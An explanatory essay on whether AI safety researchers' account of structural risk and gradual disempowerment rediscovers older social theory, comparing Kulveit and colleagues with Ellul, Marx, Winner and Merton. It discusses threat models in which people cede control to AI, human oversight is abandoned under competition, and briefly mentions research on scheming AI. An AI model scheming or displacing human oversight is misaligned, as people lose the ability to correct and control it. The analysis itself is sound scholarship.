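# Is AI Structural Risk New? Safety Researchers' Replies to the Charge of Rediscovering Social Theory

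## AI structural risk and the complaint that it repeats older social theory

AI structural risk is the risk of harm from the way artificial intelligence changes incentives and institutions, even if no machine malfunctions or rebels and nobody intends harm. The version that has drawn the most attention since 2025 is called gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, companies, governments and media producers hand more and more work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. As the economy, the state and culture stop depending on people, people slowly lose their influence over them.

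The idea of AI structural risk may sound familiar to anyone who has read Karl Marx, Max Weber or the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Critics complain that AI safety researchers have rediscovered old social theory, often without crediting it. Whether the critics are right depends on exactly what the researchers claim.

### Accident, misuse, takeover and structure

In 2019 most people who worried about AI divided its dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that somebody used AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers had not intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a long causal chain. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment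 and incentives that a technology creates for the people around it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railways, which on one prominent account helped to bring about the First World War. Mobilisation timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which put pressure even on governments with defensive aims. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if that account is right, the harm fits neither the accident category nor the misuse category, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for such cases, which is to ask whether the danger would have stayed about the same if any single person had acted differently. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off.

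Structural pressures can also contribute to what look like plain accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

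The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes the word "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That would exclude the Uber crash, where there is plenty of blame, and probably most real cases, since carelessness, malice and bad incentives usually occur together. A looser definition is more useful, under which a harm is structural if the incentives and institutions would be enough to produce it, even if accidents or ill intent are also present.

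In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales reserves the term "AI takeover" for AI systems actively seizing power, which requires machines that pursue power against the people who built them. Structural risk requires only that people keep adopting AI for ordinary reasons.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mainly about war and arms competition, with a passing mention of monopoly, lost jobs and eroded privacy. In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a much larger claim: that structural pressures alone could cost humanity its control over its own future. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six claims:

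1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
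4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems are connected, so trouble spreads. A firm that grows rich on AI can spend its money on shaping the law, and a friendlier law makes it richer still.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they cannot keep themselves alive.

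The opening claim requires only that existing systems treat people better now than they would if they could do without people. The argument therefore holds whether those systems work well or badly today. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that societies also produce wars and pollution, but rests the point on the long record of growing populations, rising wealth and longer lives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that existing systems often do a terrible job and that people get by because there is so much surplus to waste.

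The argument relies mostly on a distinction between two kinds of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment is deliberate human steering, such as a vote, a strike or a purchase. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it depends on their work and thinking, whether or not anyone tries to steer it.

The paper uses coffee as its example. People will pay for coffee, so growers, shippers and cafés supply it without a planner ordering them to. This is explicit alignment. Implicit alignment comes from the coffee trade's need for workers. Employers have to pay pickers, drivers, roasters and baristas, keep conditions tolerable enough that they turn up, and give way to some of their demands. The workers then spend their wages, partly on coffee. If machines did all of this work, people would still have the right to buy coffee,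 but those without wages would buy less of it, and firms would turn towards customers who could still pay, possibly other automated firms. Losing implicit alignment would therefore damage explicit alignment too, and a remedy that protects only the right to vote or to buy might not be enough.

Dictatorships come close to showing implicit alignment on its own. Mowshowitz points out that rulers who had established physical control over a country still had to keep its people alive and able to produce and fight, and still had to fear a revolt if they went too far. He considers the threat of revolt the most important thing missing from the paper's account. But nobody has seen a whole society operate without implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it is why people fail to notice how much they rely on implicit alignment. It also weakens the evidence, because the effects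 of losing implicit alignment have to be inferred from partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens.

People would let control pass to AI mostly because each step looks like a success to whoever takes it. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which no one decides to give up control. A financial firm's AI trading systems beat its human rivals, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, so their competitors have to follow. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

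Mowshowitz points out that the scenario doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand their instructions, turn on their users, or collude with one another. He thinks the argument also rests on an unstated premise, that people will increasingly set AI systems up to act on their own, with no owner in real control, because those who insist on staying in charge will lose to those who don't. This premise matters for judging an objection in the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The post accepts that AI could concentrate economic power heavily among some humans, but denies that humanity as a whole would lose it, since people could tax the income that AIs earn at more than half and share out the proceeds. That objection is strong if owners and governments keep real control of their machines, but much weaker if they keep only the legal title.

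The word "gradual" can also mislead. It distinguishes the process from a sudden takeover, but Mowshowitz expects the process to take a few years.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but still live well, perhaps better than before. An example is somebody who lives comfortably on a state payment funded by automated industry, but whose opinion no longer matters to anyone who runs it. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet basic needs, for instance because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. An older author may have described the first outcome well without imagining the second, so a precedent for one is not necessarily a precedent for the other.

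This is urgent because AI can already replace people in some work. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, though people still direct much of that work.

### The complaint, the parties and the replies

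Critics say that AI safety researchers have independently arrived at the same ideas as older social theorists and have often presented them as new. Long before language models existed, Marx, Weber, Ellul, the economic historian Karl Polanyi and others described markets, bureaucracies and technologies that slip out of the control of the people who live with them.

The complaint that AI structural risk repeats older social theory combines two charges, one about originality and one about credit, and either can be true without the other. The charge about credit hardly applies to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who openly took the word "structure" from the social sciences. They also asked social scientists and historians to join the work, while remarking that most social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI. Kulveit and colleagues are more open to the charge. They did not ignore social thought,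 since they cite the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Charles Tilly, the political scientist Michael Lipsky and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. But they do not cite Marx, Weber, Polanyi or Ellul, or the political theorists Hannah Arendt and Langdon Winner.

The parties do not divide neatly into two camps. The AI safety researchers, many of them trained in machine learning, came to the subject from the problem of making a single AI system do what its designers intend. Philosophers of technology tend to answer that the loss of control has already happened. Heystee (2023) argued this in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, against earlier warnings about rogue AI, two years before Kulveit and colleagues published. Critics who draw on sociology often object on other grounds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits the gradual scenarios with a substantive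 contribution and does not accuse anyone of borrowing, but objects that the scenarios use social science superficially and so leave out conflict and organised resistance. Political scientists are on both sides. Zwetsloot was finishing a doctorate in political science when the 2019 article appeared, and Dafoe had studied the causes of war.

Four replies to the charge are worth testing.

- AI removes human bottlenecks, the points where a system cannot go on unless people work, pay, obey or agree, and earlier technologies always left some of these in place.
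- AI could enter the economy, the state and culture together, so that no institution would remain outside to correct the rest.
- AI changes things too fast for societies to adapt as they did to industrialisation.
- Reinventing an old idea does no harm if the new version leads to different practical conclusions.

Only the last of these, which excuses reinvention, presupposes that someone has alleged it. The others are arguments for novelty made for other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues make the argument about bottlenecks in three passages, on the economy, culture and the state, that present AI as a "unique disruptor". They are addressing readers who expect AI to turn out like earlier technologies, and they name no critic. They come closer to a rebuttal when they address what they call a natural objection, that checks and balances between institutions would halt the drift, but that objection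 concerns whether the danger is real, not who described it first. Writers mention speed mainly to warn how little time there is, as Mowshowitz does in his remark about the word "gradual".

Showing that AI differs from the steam engine does not show that the resulting danger differs from what Marx or Ellul described, because both wrote about whole social orders and not only about particular machines. That second claim requires a comparison with their texts, which most people who argued that AI is different had no reason to make. Their arguments can still help answer the charge of repeating older social theory, although they were made for another purpose.

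## The case that social theorists said it first

Critics who think AI safety researchers have reinvented social theory can find their best evidence in Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul described a society that had stopped pursuing human ends, although no machine had rebelled and nobody had planned the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar society, but they place it in the future and attribute it to AI.

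### Ellul's six features of technique

Ellul's definition of technique, which Heystee quotes, covers all "methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. It includes ways of keeping accounts and drilling recruits as well as machines like the power loom. People have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to make a spark. But Ellul thought that before the late eighteenth century techniques were few and local, and people fitted them into a way of life they valued for other reasons. Since then, he thought, people have had to adapt to the techniques. He attributed six features to modern technique, which can be compared one at a time with the argument for gradual disempowerment.

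Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that once people have measured which of two methods is more efficient, they no longer choose between them, just as they don't choose whether four is greater than three. Those who accept the result tend to win their wars and produce more goods, so they are mostly content with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand decisions to AI in much the same way, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. The two arguments are closely similar, though the motives differ a little. Ellul's engineer adopts a method because the measurements convince him, whereas a manager in the newer argument may distrust the AI and adopt it anyway because a competitor has.

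Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows out of its own results. Each new method creates problems that only further methods can solve, and it hardly matters who solves them. Heystee applies this to AI, arguing that engineers developed software to read images and language because earlier technology had left people with more data than they could process. Kulveit and colleagues' paper contains two good parallels. Officials who want to review the decisions of a government's AI may need more AI to do it. And firms that expect a task to be automated stop training people for it, which makes automation more necessary when it arrives.

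Monism is the claim that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good ones and refuse the bad. Ellul's example was nuclear energy, which he thought researchers could develop only by first developing the bomb. The example is weaker than it looks. The bomb programme paid for a reactor in Chicago, but that reactor was running in 1942, before anyone had built a bomb. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on monism, and their proposals contradict it. They would bar AI from acting alone in some areas, tax the revenue it generates, and build other AI systems to represent people's interests.

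The fourth feature is the necessary linking of techniques. Ellul traced a chain that began with productive machinery. Factory owners needed new commercial methods to keep the machines busy, and the growing output needed workers and buyers living close together in cities. The cities then needed planners, and mass amusement to make life in them tolerable. Each link is a practical need, because one method cannot work well without the next. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that trouble in one part of society spreads to the others, but mostly through leverage, as when a firm spends its profits on lobbying. They add a step with no obvious counterpart in Ellul's chain, which is that state support for people whom AI has put out of work can backfire, because those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

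Universalism, for Ellul, meant that modern methods had reached nearly every country and nearly every activity within it. Even artists could not ignore the techniques of finance and telecommunication that brought their work to the public. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as spreading in the same two ways. They follow it through the economy, culture and the state, and they expect governments to adopt it because rival governments do.

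Autonomy, the last feature, sums up the others. Ellul held that technical change drives economic and political change, not the reverse, and that people judge technical work only by technical standards, so moral objections carry no weight. He also saw organisations steadily reducing people's role in any operation, from factory work to flying aircraft, because people make it less efficient. Where organisations could not remove people, they trained them to behave more like the machines. Seventy years later, Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments whose systems bypass human input as a source of error or delay.

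Five of the six features therefore have a recognisable counterpart, and some of the parallels are very close. The match breaks down because Ellul thought people would still be needed. Winner (1977) quotes him in *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control: "Human beings are, indeed, always necessary." Ellul went on to say that anyone with the right training could do the job. The people he describes are interchangeable and have lost their say, but someone still has to do the work, so employers and governments have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. This is presumably why mass amusement appears in his chain. Ellul therefore described a world that has mostly lost explicit alignment but kept implicit alignment.

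### Whether control has already gone

Ellul's modern followers may reply that this difference is small because the important loss has already happened. Heystee argued this in 2023 against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger of runaway AI famous, and the Center for AI Safety, which had warned of AI systems going rogue. Heystee calls something out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back into line with them. In Heystee's view, technological society already meets that description because people organise it around efficiency rather than any end they have freely chosen.

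Heystee avoids the word "rogue" because a rogue machine would oppose and frustrate people, whereas schools and workplaces teach people to want what technique can supply, so most of them help willingly. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that companies now lobby against AI rules to protect future profits, states compete for advantage, and some people in relationships with AI companions try to reduce the stigma.

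According to Heystee, Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety made three mistakes. They expected the danger to come from an identifiable machine, they assumed that people could still redirect technical development, and they put the loss of control in the future. Kulveit and colleagues, writing later, avoid the first mistake, since their scenario contains nothing that anyone could switch off. But they share the other two assumptions, because they hold that large institutions still serve people fairly well and that it is not too late to intervene.

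It is less clear whether these are really mistakes. Heystee's case rests almost entirely on Ellul, and Heystee admits that Ellul made little effort to prove that technique is autonomous, because he thought it was evident from the other five features. Winner also quotes Ellul telling American readers that events would go as he described unless people pulled themselves together or something unforeseen intervened. This conditional prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have already lost control. Heystee is cautious about AI too, and defers to technical experts on how likely a rogue superintelligence is. Heystee's complaint is that warnings about the future make people believe they are in control today.

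### A theme that people keep discovering

The charge of rediscovery is nearly fifty years old. In 1977 Winner remarked that one observer after another "discovers" technology and announces it as something new. He had found the fear that technology develops independently of human direction in Thomas Carlyle, Ralph Waldo Emerson and Henry Thoreau, and later in the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. He thought the idea bizarre on its face and wanted to know why so many sensible people held it.

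One of the earliest figures in Winner's account is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought in the eighteenth century that metalworking and farming had taken away people's freedom. Smiths needed someone to grow their food, farmers wanted iron tools, and before long neither could live without the other, though nobody had forced this on them. Winner concludes that people can lose their freedom by coming to depend on arrangements they cannot leave, even if nobody restrains them. This is a good precedent for the idea in gradual disempowerment that the loss happens gradually.

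Karl Marx took the next large step by arguing that factory workers put their effort and skill into products and machines that then confront them as a hostile power. In *Capital* he called the mechanised factory a "mechanical monster" with workers as its appendages. Winner regards Marx's account as the first coherent theory of technology out of control. By the twentieth century, writers on technology had settled on a handful of claims. People depend on their devices to an unhealthy degree, and complex technology imposes a stricter discipline on them than any earlier arrangement did. They come to treat technical means as ends, or redefine their ends to suit the means. Living among sophisticated machines changes their habits and motives, and the systems grow too large for anyone to understand. Kulveit and colleagues share several of these worries, for example about laws too complicated for citizens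 to follow and markets too fast for human investors.

But the closest precedent for implicit alignment in Winner's book comes from E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and a vast Machine supplies everything they need. One character tells his friends that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." That sentence contains the basic idea of implicit alignment and the consequence of losing it. Forster's Machine still needs people, who are like blood cells in its arteries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need. Forster had the idea before them, but he gave no reason to expect that a real economy or state would stop needing people.

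The argument also resembles a familiar criticism of capitalism, that firms pursuing profit treat people as disposable. The writer Ted Chiang has compared corporations to the runaway AI that technologists fear. The resemblance is only partial, because gradual disempowerment applies to states as well as firms, including communist states that abolished private enterprise and killed millions of their own citizens.

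Some of this process does not require capable AI. Companies already make staff read from fixed scripts and judge them by metrics that leave out much of what workers and customers care about. Wealthy interests already buy advertising and political influence. Where crude software or none at all is enough to produce the harm, the older critics have the better claim to the idea. AI may still make such harms worse, but that point is much less novel.

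### What the 2025 paper cites

The accusation that this earlier work was not credited is easier to check than the one about originality. The January 2025 version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues lists 70 references. It omits Marx, Weber, Polanyi, Ellul, Arendt, Winner, Forster and Lewis Mumford, the American historian who described modern society as a "megamachine".

Kulveit and colleagues do give social scientists proper credit for much of their most important claim about governments, which is that governments treat people better when they need them. The paper cites Tilly for the claim that rulers who needed labour, taxes and soldiers came to give their people more of a say, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani for the contrasting case of states that live on oil revenue. It cites the political scientist Margaret Levi for the idea that even tax collection depends on people's willingness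 to pay, and Lipsky for the point that officials use judgement when they apply a rule. It also cites Giddens for the point that people shape large social systems which then shape their future.

Its section on related work comes closer to Ellul's ideas. It covers Allan Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, and Dominic Leggett's argument that corporate capitalism already conflicts with human welfare. It also quotes a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states, where "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This is very nearly Ellul's automatism, but the section credits it to MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote seventy years after him.

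Kulveit and colleagues present their argument as a generalisation of earlier work that looked at the economy or culture separately. They also credit other AI researchers, including Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described companies gradually handing control to AI under competitive pressure.

The paper credits the political scientists but not the philosophical critics of technology, so the charge of "without attribution" is true only of the critics. It is fair to fault the paper's scholarship for this, because someone who read only this paper would not learn that people had been writing about technology out of control since the early nineteenth century. But the missing references don't prove that anyone borrowed an idea and hid the source, since they would also be missing if the ideas had been reinvented independently.

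### Two complaints that contradict each other

Winner explains a disagreement among the theorists with a story about Edgar Allan Poe, who in 1835 saw a touring mechanical chess player and argued, correctly, that a man was hidden inside. Marx also found a man behind the machinery of the factory. This was the capitalist, whom he called the "master", and who used for his own benefit the power that the machinery took from the workers. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought the master had become redundant, because although a ruling class might benefit most from the system, anyone in its place would have to run it the same way.

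Critics of AI safety disagree about whether anyone controls technology. Heystee follows Ellul and says that it has already escaped control. Others follow Marx and answer talk of runaway AI by naming the people in charge of it. Governments publish national AI strategies and pay for research, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and companies decide which systems to build and how quickly. On this view, some people do control AI, and the trouble is that most people have no part in it. Jedlička's objection that the gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance fits better with this second complaint, since resistance requires somebody to resist. The two complaints cannot both be right about the present, because technology has not escaped human control if identifiable people steer it.

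Winner questions the position he calls voluntarist, although his account of it is easy to cite in support of Marx. In that account, he wrote that behind modernisation there are always the modernisers, and behind industrialisation the industrialists. But he noticed that scholars who praised free choice also described modernisation as a process nobody could stop. He called it "an odd freedom" if people can only ever choose the next step in technical expansion.

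If Heystee is right, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to say that people still steer their institutions, and "loss of control" is not a new danger. The danger from AI remains and may even be greater. Most people in rich countries still have food, schooling and wages. If this isn't because they steer their institutions, the likeliest explanation is that employers and governments need these people. AI would then threaten that need, which is their main remaining protection.

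Marx's version could weaken the argument more. If owners and ministers keep control of their machines, AI will concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from humanity as a whole. That might be terrible for everyone else, but it differs from the outcome Kulveit and colleagues predict and calls for different remedies.

But the objection has to show that the people in charge could act differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if any one of these people had chosen otherwise. A chief executive who slows down may simply lose customers to one who does not. A limit on chip exports may change which country leads without changing how far any of them goes. There are surely some decisions that would have changed the danger if made differently, and a critic who wants to use Marx against the AI argument needs to find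 them.

The objection also assumes that the master can stay in control once machines do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because AI may work too fast, and at too large and complex a scale, for its owners to oversee. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth is not enough to keep power when the economy changes. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their decline is weak evidence that the owners of AI would lose power to the AI itself.

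Winner said that whether technology is out of control depends on which particular claim one has in mind. He thought Ellul was badly wrong about how science and invention proceed, because Ellul treated them as one activity and made their progress look far more orderly than historians have found. But he considered many of Ellul's conclusions formidable. His own diagnosis was "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". He argued that people build a new social order piece by piece and never debate it as a whole, because they think of technology as a neutral tool. He said it was as if the American founders had slept through the constitutional convention of 1787.

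Winner's account is probably the closest of these precedents to gradual disempowerment as a process. It also partly reconciles the two complaints, because nobody may be deciding where the decisions lead even if there is a person behind each one. But Winner's remedies assume that people can still change their technology once they stop sleepwalking. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time people notice, their votes, strikes and spending will be too weak to change anything.

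## How to tell a rediscovery from a new idea

Someone who says that AI safety researchers are repeating social theory may be complaining about credit, about originality, or about objections that earlier readers raised and the researchers missed. Critics tend to make these three complaints together, but each needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the other two are false.

Charles Darwin, for instance, gave too little credit in 1859. The first edition of *On the Origin of Species* had no history of earlier writing on evolution, and he added one in later editions. But natural selection, worked out in that much detail, was new, and Darwin spent a chapter on the difficulties facing his theory. A good textbook, by contrast, adds nothing new, although its author credits everyone and goes through the standard objections.

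One example of missed objections comes from AI safety itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a paper on "scheming", which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. The paper raises the concern that people who study scheming are repeating the mistakes of ape-language researchers fifty years ago, whose field suffered from confirmation bias and too little contact with outsiders. Scheming AI is a new subject, and nobody suggests that the AI researchers copied anything from primatologists, but they may not have learned from what went wrong. Jedlička's objection to the gradual scenarios is of the same kind.

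Overlooking an objection probably does the most harm, because it can leave people confident in a bad argument or policy, while a missing citation is mainly unfair to the earlier author.

### Why researchers miss the older work

AI safety grew up largely outside universities. Until recently, most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, told Transformer. The researchers set up their own training programmes and found their own donors, many connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among its main concerns. (One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) They publish much of their work on the forum LessWrong, partly because they believe they have little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that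 even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years anywhere else.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to do it. So Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, knew about this problem well before the paper appeared.

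Computer scientists also complain about reinvention within their own field. Academics who study language processing have said that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, "rediscover" existing methods. If this can happen between two branches of computer science, it is not surprising that a machine-learning researcher would be unfamiliar with the work of a French sociologist writing in 1954.

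In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, about 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. AI ethics draws on critical theory and the social study of science and technology, so it is the neighbouring field most likely to have introduced safety researchers to Marx or Winner. But researchers can read authors they have never written with, and the study left out preprints, where much of the writing on structural risk first appears.

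*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways the same two fields deal with their differences. In "radical confrontation" people try to discredit the other side, and in "disengagement" they refuse to discuss the disagreement. In "compartmentalized coexistence" they share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which people set out where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

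They warn that compartmentalized coexistence can lead researchers in one field to rediscover concepts from the other without citing them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that the two fields' writing has become more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics. Part of that change may come from AI writing tools, which make everybody's prose more similar. Neither study covers older social theory, so we don't know how many AI safety researchers have read Ellul.

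Even researchers who look for older versions of their idea may not recognise them. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published an essay on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action, a subject that overlaps heavily with structural risk. Muller quotes its opening in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. Merton observes there that almost every social thinker had touched on the problem, but in such different contexts and vocabularies that people overlooked how much they had in common. Similarly, someone who searches for "alignment" will miss older work that uses the word "technique". Merton credited fourteen predecessors, from Machiavelli to Max Weber, in one footnote, then went on to the systematic analysis he thought was missing. Kulveit and colleagues could easily have done the same.

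Sometimes authors leave out a source because its idea has become common knowledge. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". It might excuse someone who mentions the rigidity of bureaucracies without citing Weber, but it is a poor excuse for omitting Ellul, whose ideas few people in machine learning take for granted.

### Rediscovery, anticipation and adumbration

Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people independently made similar discoveries, some almost simultaneously and some years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton thought the pattern suggested that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem.

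People had also been rediscovering this idea for centuries. Merton named Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among those who had come upon it, and found parts of it in Francis Bacon. It bothered him that the idea seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension", though he said he was not asking who had stated it first. By that standard, people who rediscover an idea deserve criticism mainly if they add nothing to it.

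In a 1968 essay, "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory", Merton distinguished three degrees of resemblance between an old idea and a new one. The history of natural selection includes examples of all three.

- **Rediscovery** means that the later idea is the same in substance as the earlier one, or does the same job, and that its author reached it independently. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection in the Malay Archipelago and posted his account to Darwin, who had written down essentially the same theory in an unpublished essay of 1844.
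- **Anticipation** means that the earlier version overlaps with the later one, but its author did not concentrate on the same point or draw the same implications. Patrick Matthew described natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book about growing timber for ships, and did very little with it. Darwin, who had not known of the book, acknowledged in 1860 that Matthew had anticipated him.
- **Adumbration** is a vague foreshadowing, with almost none of the implications worked out. Aristotle reports, in order to reject it, a view he associates with Empedocles, that the parts of animals came together by chance and only the well-suited combinations survived. The passage contains nothing about small inherited differences that add up to new species. Darwin later quoted it and said that it "shadowed forth" his principle.

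Merton also coined the word "adumbrationism" for the habit of searching old texts for such hints and using them to belittle new work. The geologist Charles Lyell did something similar, though he meant no harm, when he repeatedly described Darwin's theory as a modification of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's. Darwin protested in an 1863 letter. He wrote that Plato, Buffon and his own grandfather had all held the obvious view that species must have descended from other species if they were not created separately, and that he could see nothing else in common between Lamarck's work and his own.

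The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made the same point more generally in a 1916 address. Molinsky's *Quotations in Context* identifies the address as the source of the line "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it."

Forster's line about the Machine letting people die is too definite to be an adumbration, but he didn't develop the thought, so "anticipation" seems about right. Ellul is harder to place. His account of how people lose their say is so close to that of Kulveit and colleagues that they look like rediscoverers on that point. But he said the opposite of what they say about whether people will remain necessary, so it would be odd to credit him with anticipating that claim.

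### Three tests for novelty

Merton's categories turn on how many implications two authors share, and readers could argue about that for a long time. Three narrower questions are easier to answer when comparing an argument about AI with an older text:

1. Does AI add a cause that the older author did not have, or push a known cause to a value that the older author did not consider?
2. Does the argument about AI predict something that the older account does not?
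3. Does it call for a different remedy?

If every answer is no, the argument about AI is a rediscovery in Merton's strict sense, regardless of who cites whom. A yes indicates possible residual novelty, meaning whatever is new in the argument beyond what the precedents already contain.

Two accounts make different predictions only if they disagree about something that could happen. Like Ellul, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have less say over technology, so more evidence of that would not favor either account. The accounts disagree about whether anyone will still have a reason to feed and train people.

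A different remedy is weaker evidence of a new idea than a different cause or prediction. Two writers may propose different remedies for the same danger because one of them has better tools or dislikes governments. A new remedy therefore counts as evidence only if it follows from a difference in the danger itself.

The comparison also has to use what the older author wrote. A follower of Ellul can easily extend his ideas to a world without workers, but the extension would be the follower's new idea. The opposite mistake is to understate the precedent, for example by treating Ellul as a writer about factory machinery when he also had bookkeeping and propaganda in mind. AI researchers who want to look original are more likely to understate it.

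### When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

Under the question about causes, a familiar cause can count as new if it reaches a level not seen before. This is easy to abuse, because people can present almost any increase as unprecedented. An invented example shows when the claim is justified.

Suppose that a country's output would fall by 60% if all its people refused to cooperate. Suppose also that meeting the public's demands would cost the government 15% of output, and that it gives way whenever a refusal would cost at least as much. If everyone contributes equally, a quarter of the population can make the government give way by refusing, since a quarter of 60 is 15.

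If dependence then falls to 20%, three quarters of the population must refuse before the government gives way. That is much harder to organise, but people can still influence the government in the same way, and better unions or parties could make up for some of the lost influence. When dependence reaches zero, organisation stops helping, because the government loses nothing even if everyone refuses at once. The fall from 20% to zero is half the size of the fall from 60% to 20%, but it ends a kind of influence that the larger fall only weakened.

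Refusal stops working before the government's dependence on people reaches zero. Once dependence drops below 15%, the government loses less from even a unanimous refusal than from giving in. So pointing out that AI will never do everything is a weak reply. The threshold depends on what people are asking for and on how much the government loses by ignoring or repressing them, and nobody knows where it lies for a real country.

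Some contributions also matter more than others in practice. People might do only 20% of the work, but if that includes keeping the power stations running, their refusal stops nearly everything. A human bottleneck like this can keep dependence on people close to 100% until somebody automates that job, and then dependence may collapse very quickly. The share of work that people do is therefore a poor guide to their leverage. The last few tasks left to workers can protect their influence while machines take over the rest, and historians who saw that influence last might wrongly conclude that those tasks hardly mattered.

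If dependence on people fell to zero, they would lose one source of protection, but that alone would not disempower them. They could still have property, courts, weapons or machines that obey them, and a government might treat them well out of conviction. Anyone who claims that AI makes the danger different in kind has to show both that dependence can fall far enough and that the other protections would fail without it.

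### The authors' own disagreement

Not everyone who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper thinks it describes a break with the past. One of them discussed this online with a sceptic, who argued that people have less control to lose than the paper implies. The sceptic said that a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably get a company to switch off a data centre. The sceptic added that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that until now AI has had little to do with it. Another participant replied that a large enough majority could act by passing a law.

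The co-author thought the sceptic was wrong about the last couple of years, and wrong about the longer history too if one counts every technology that processes information, models people and helps turn money into influence. The co-author's examples were algorithmic trading and marketing. The co-author identified with the "continuation" camp and said David Duvenaud, another co-author, would stress that things change once people become redundant.

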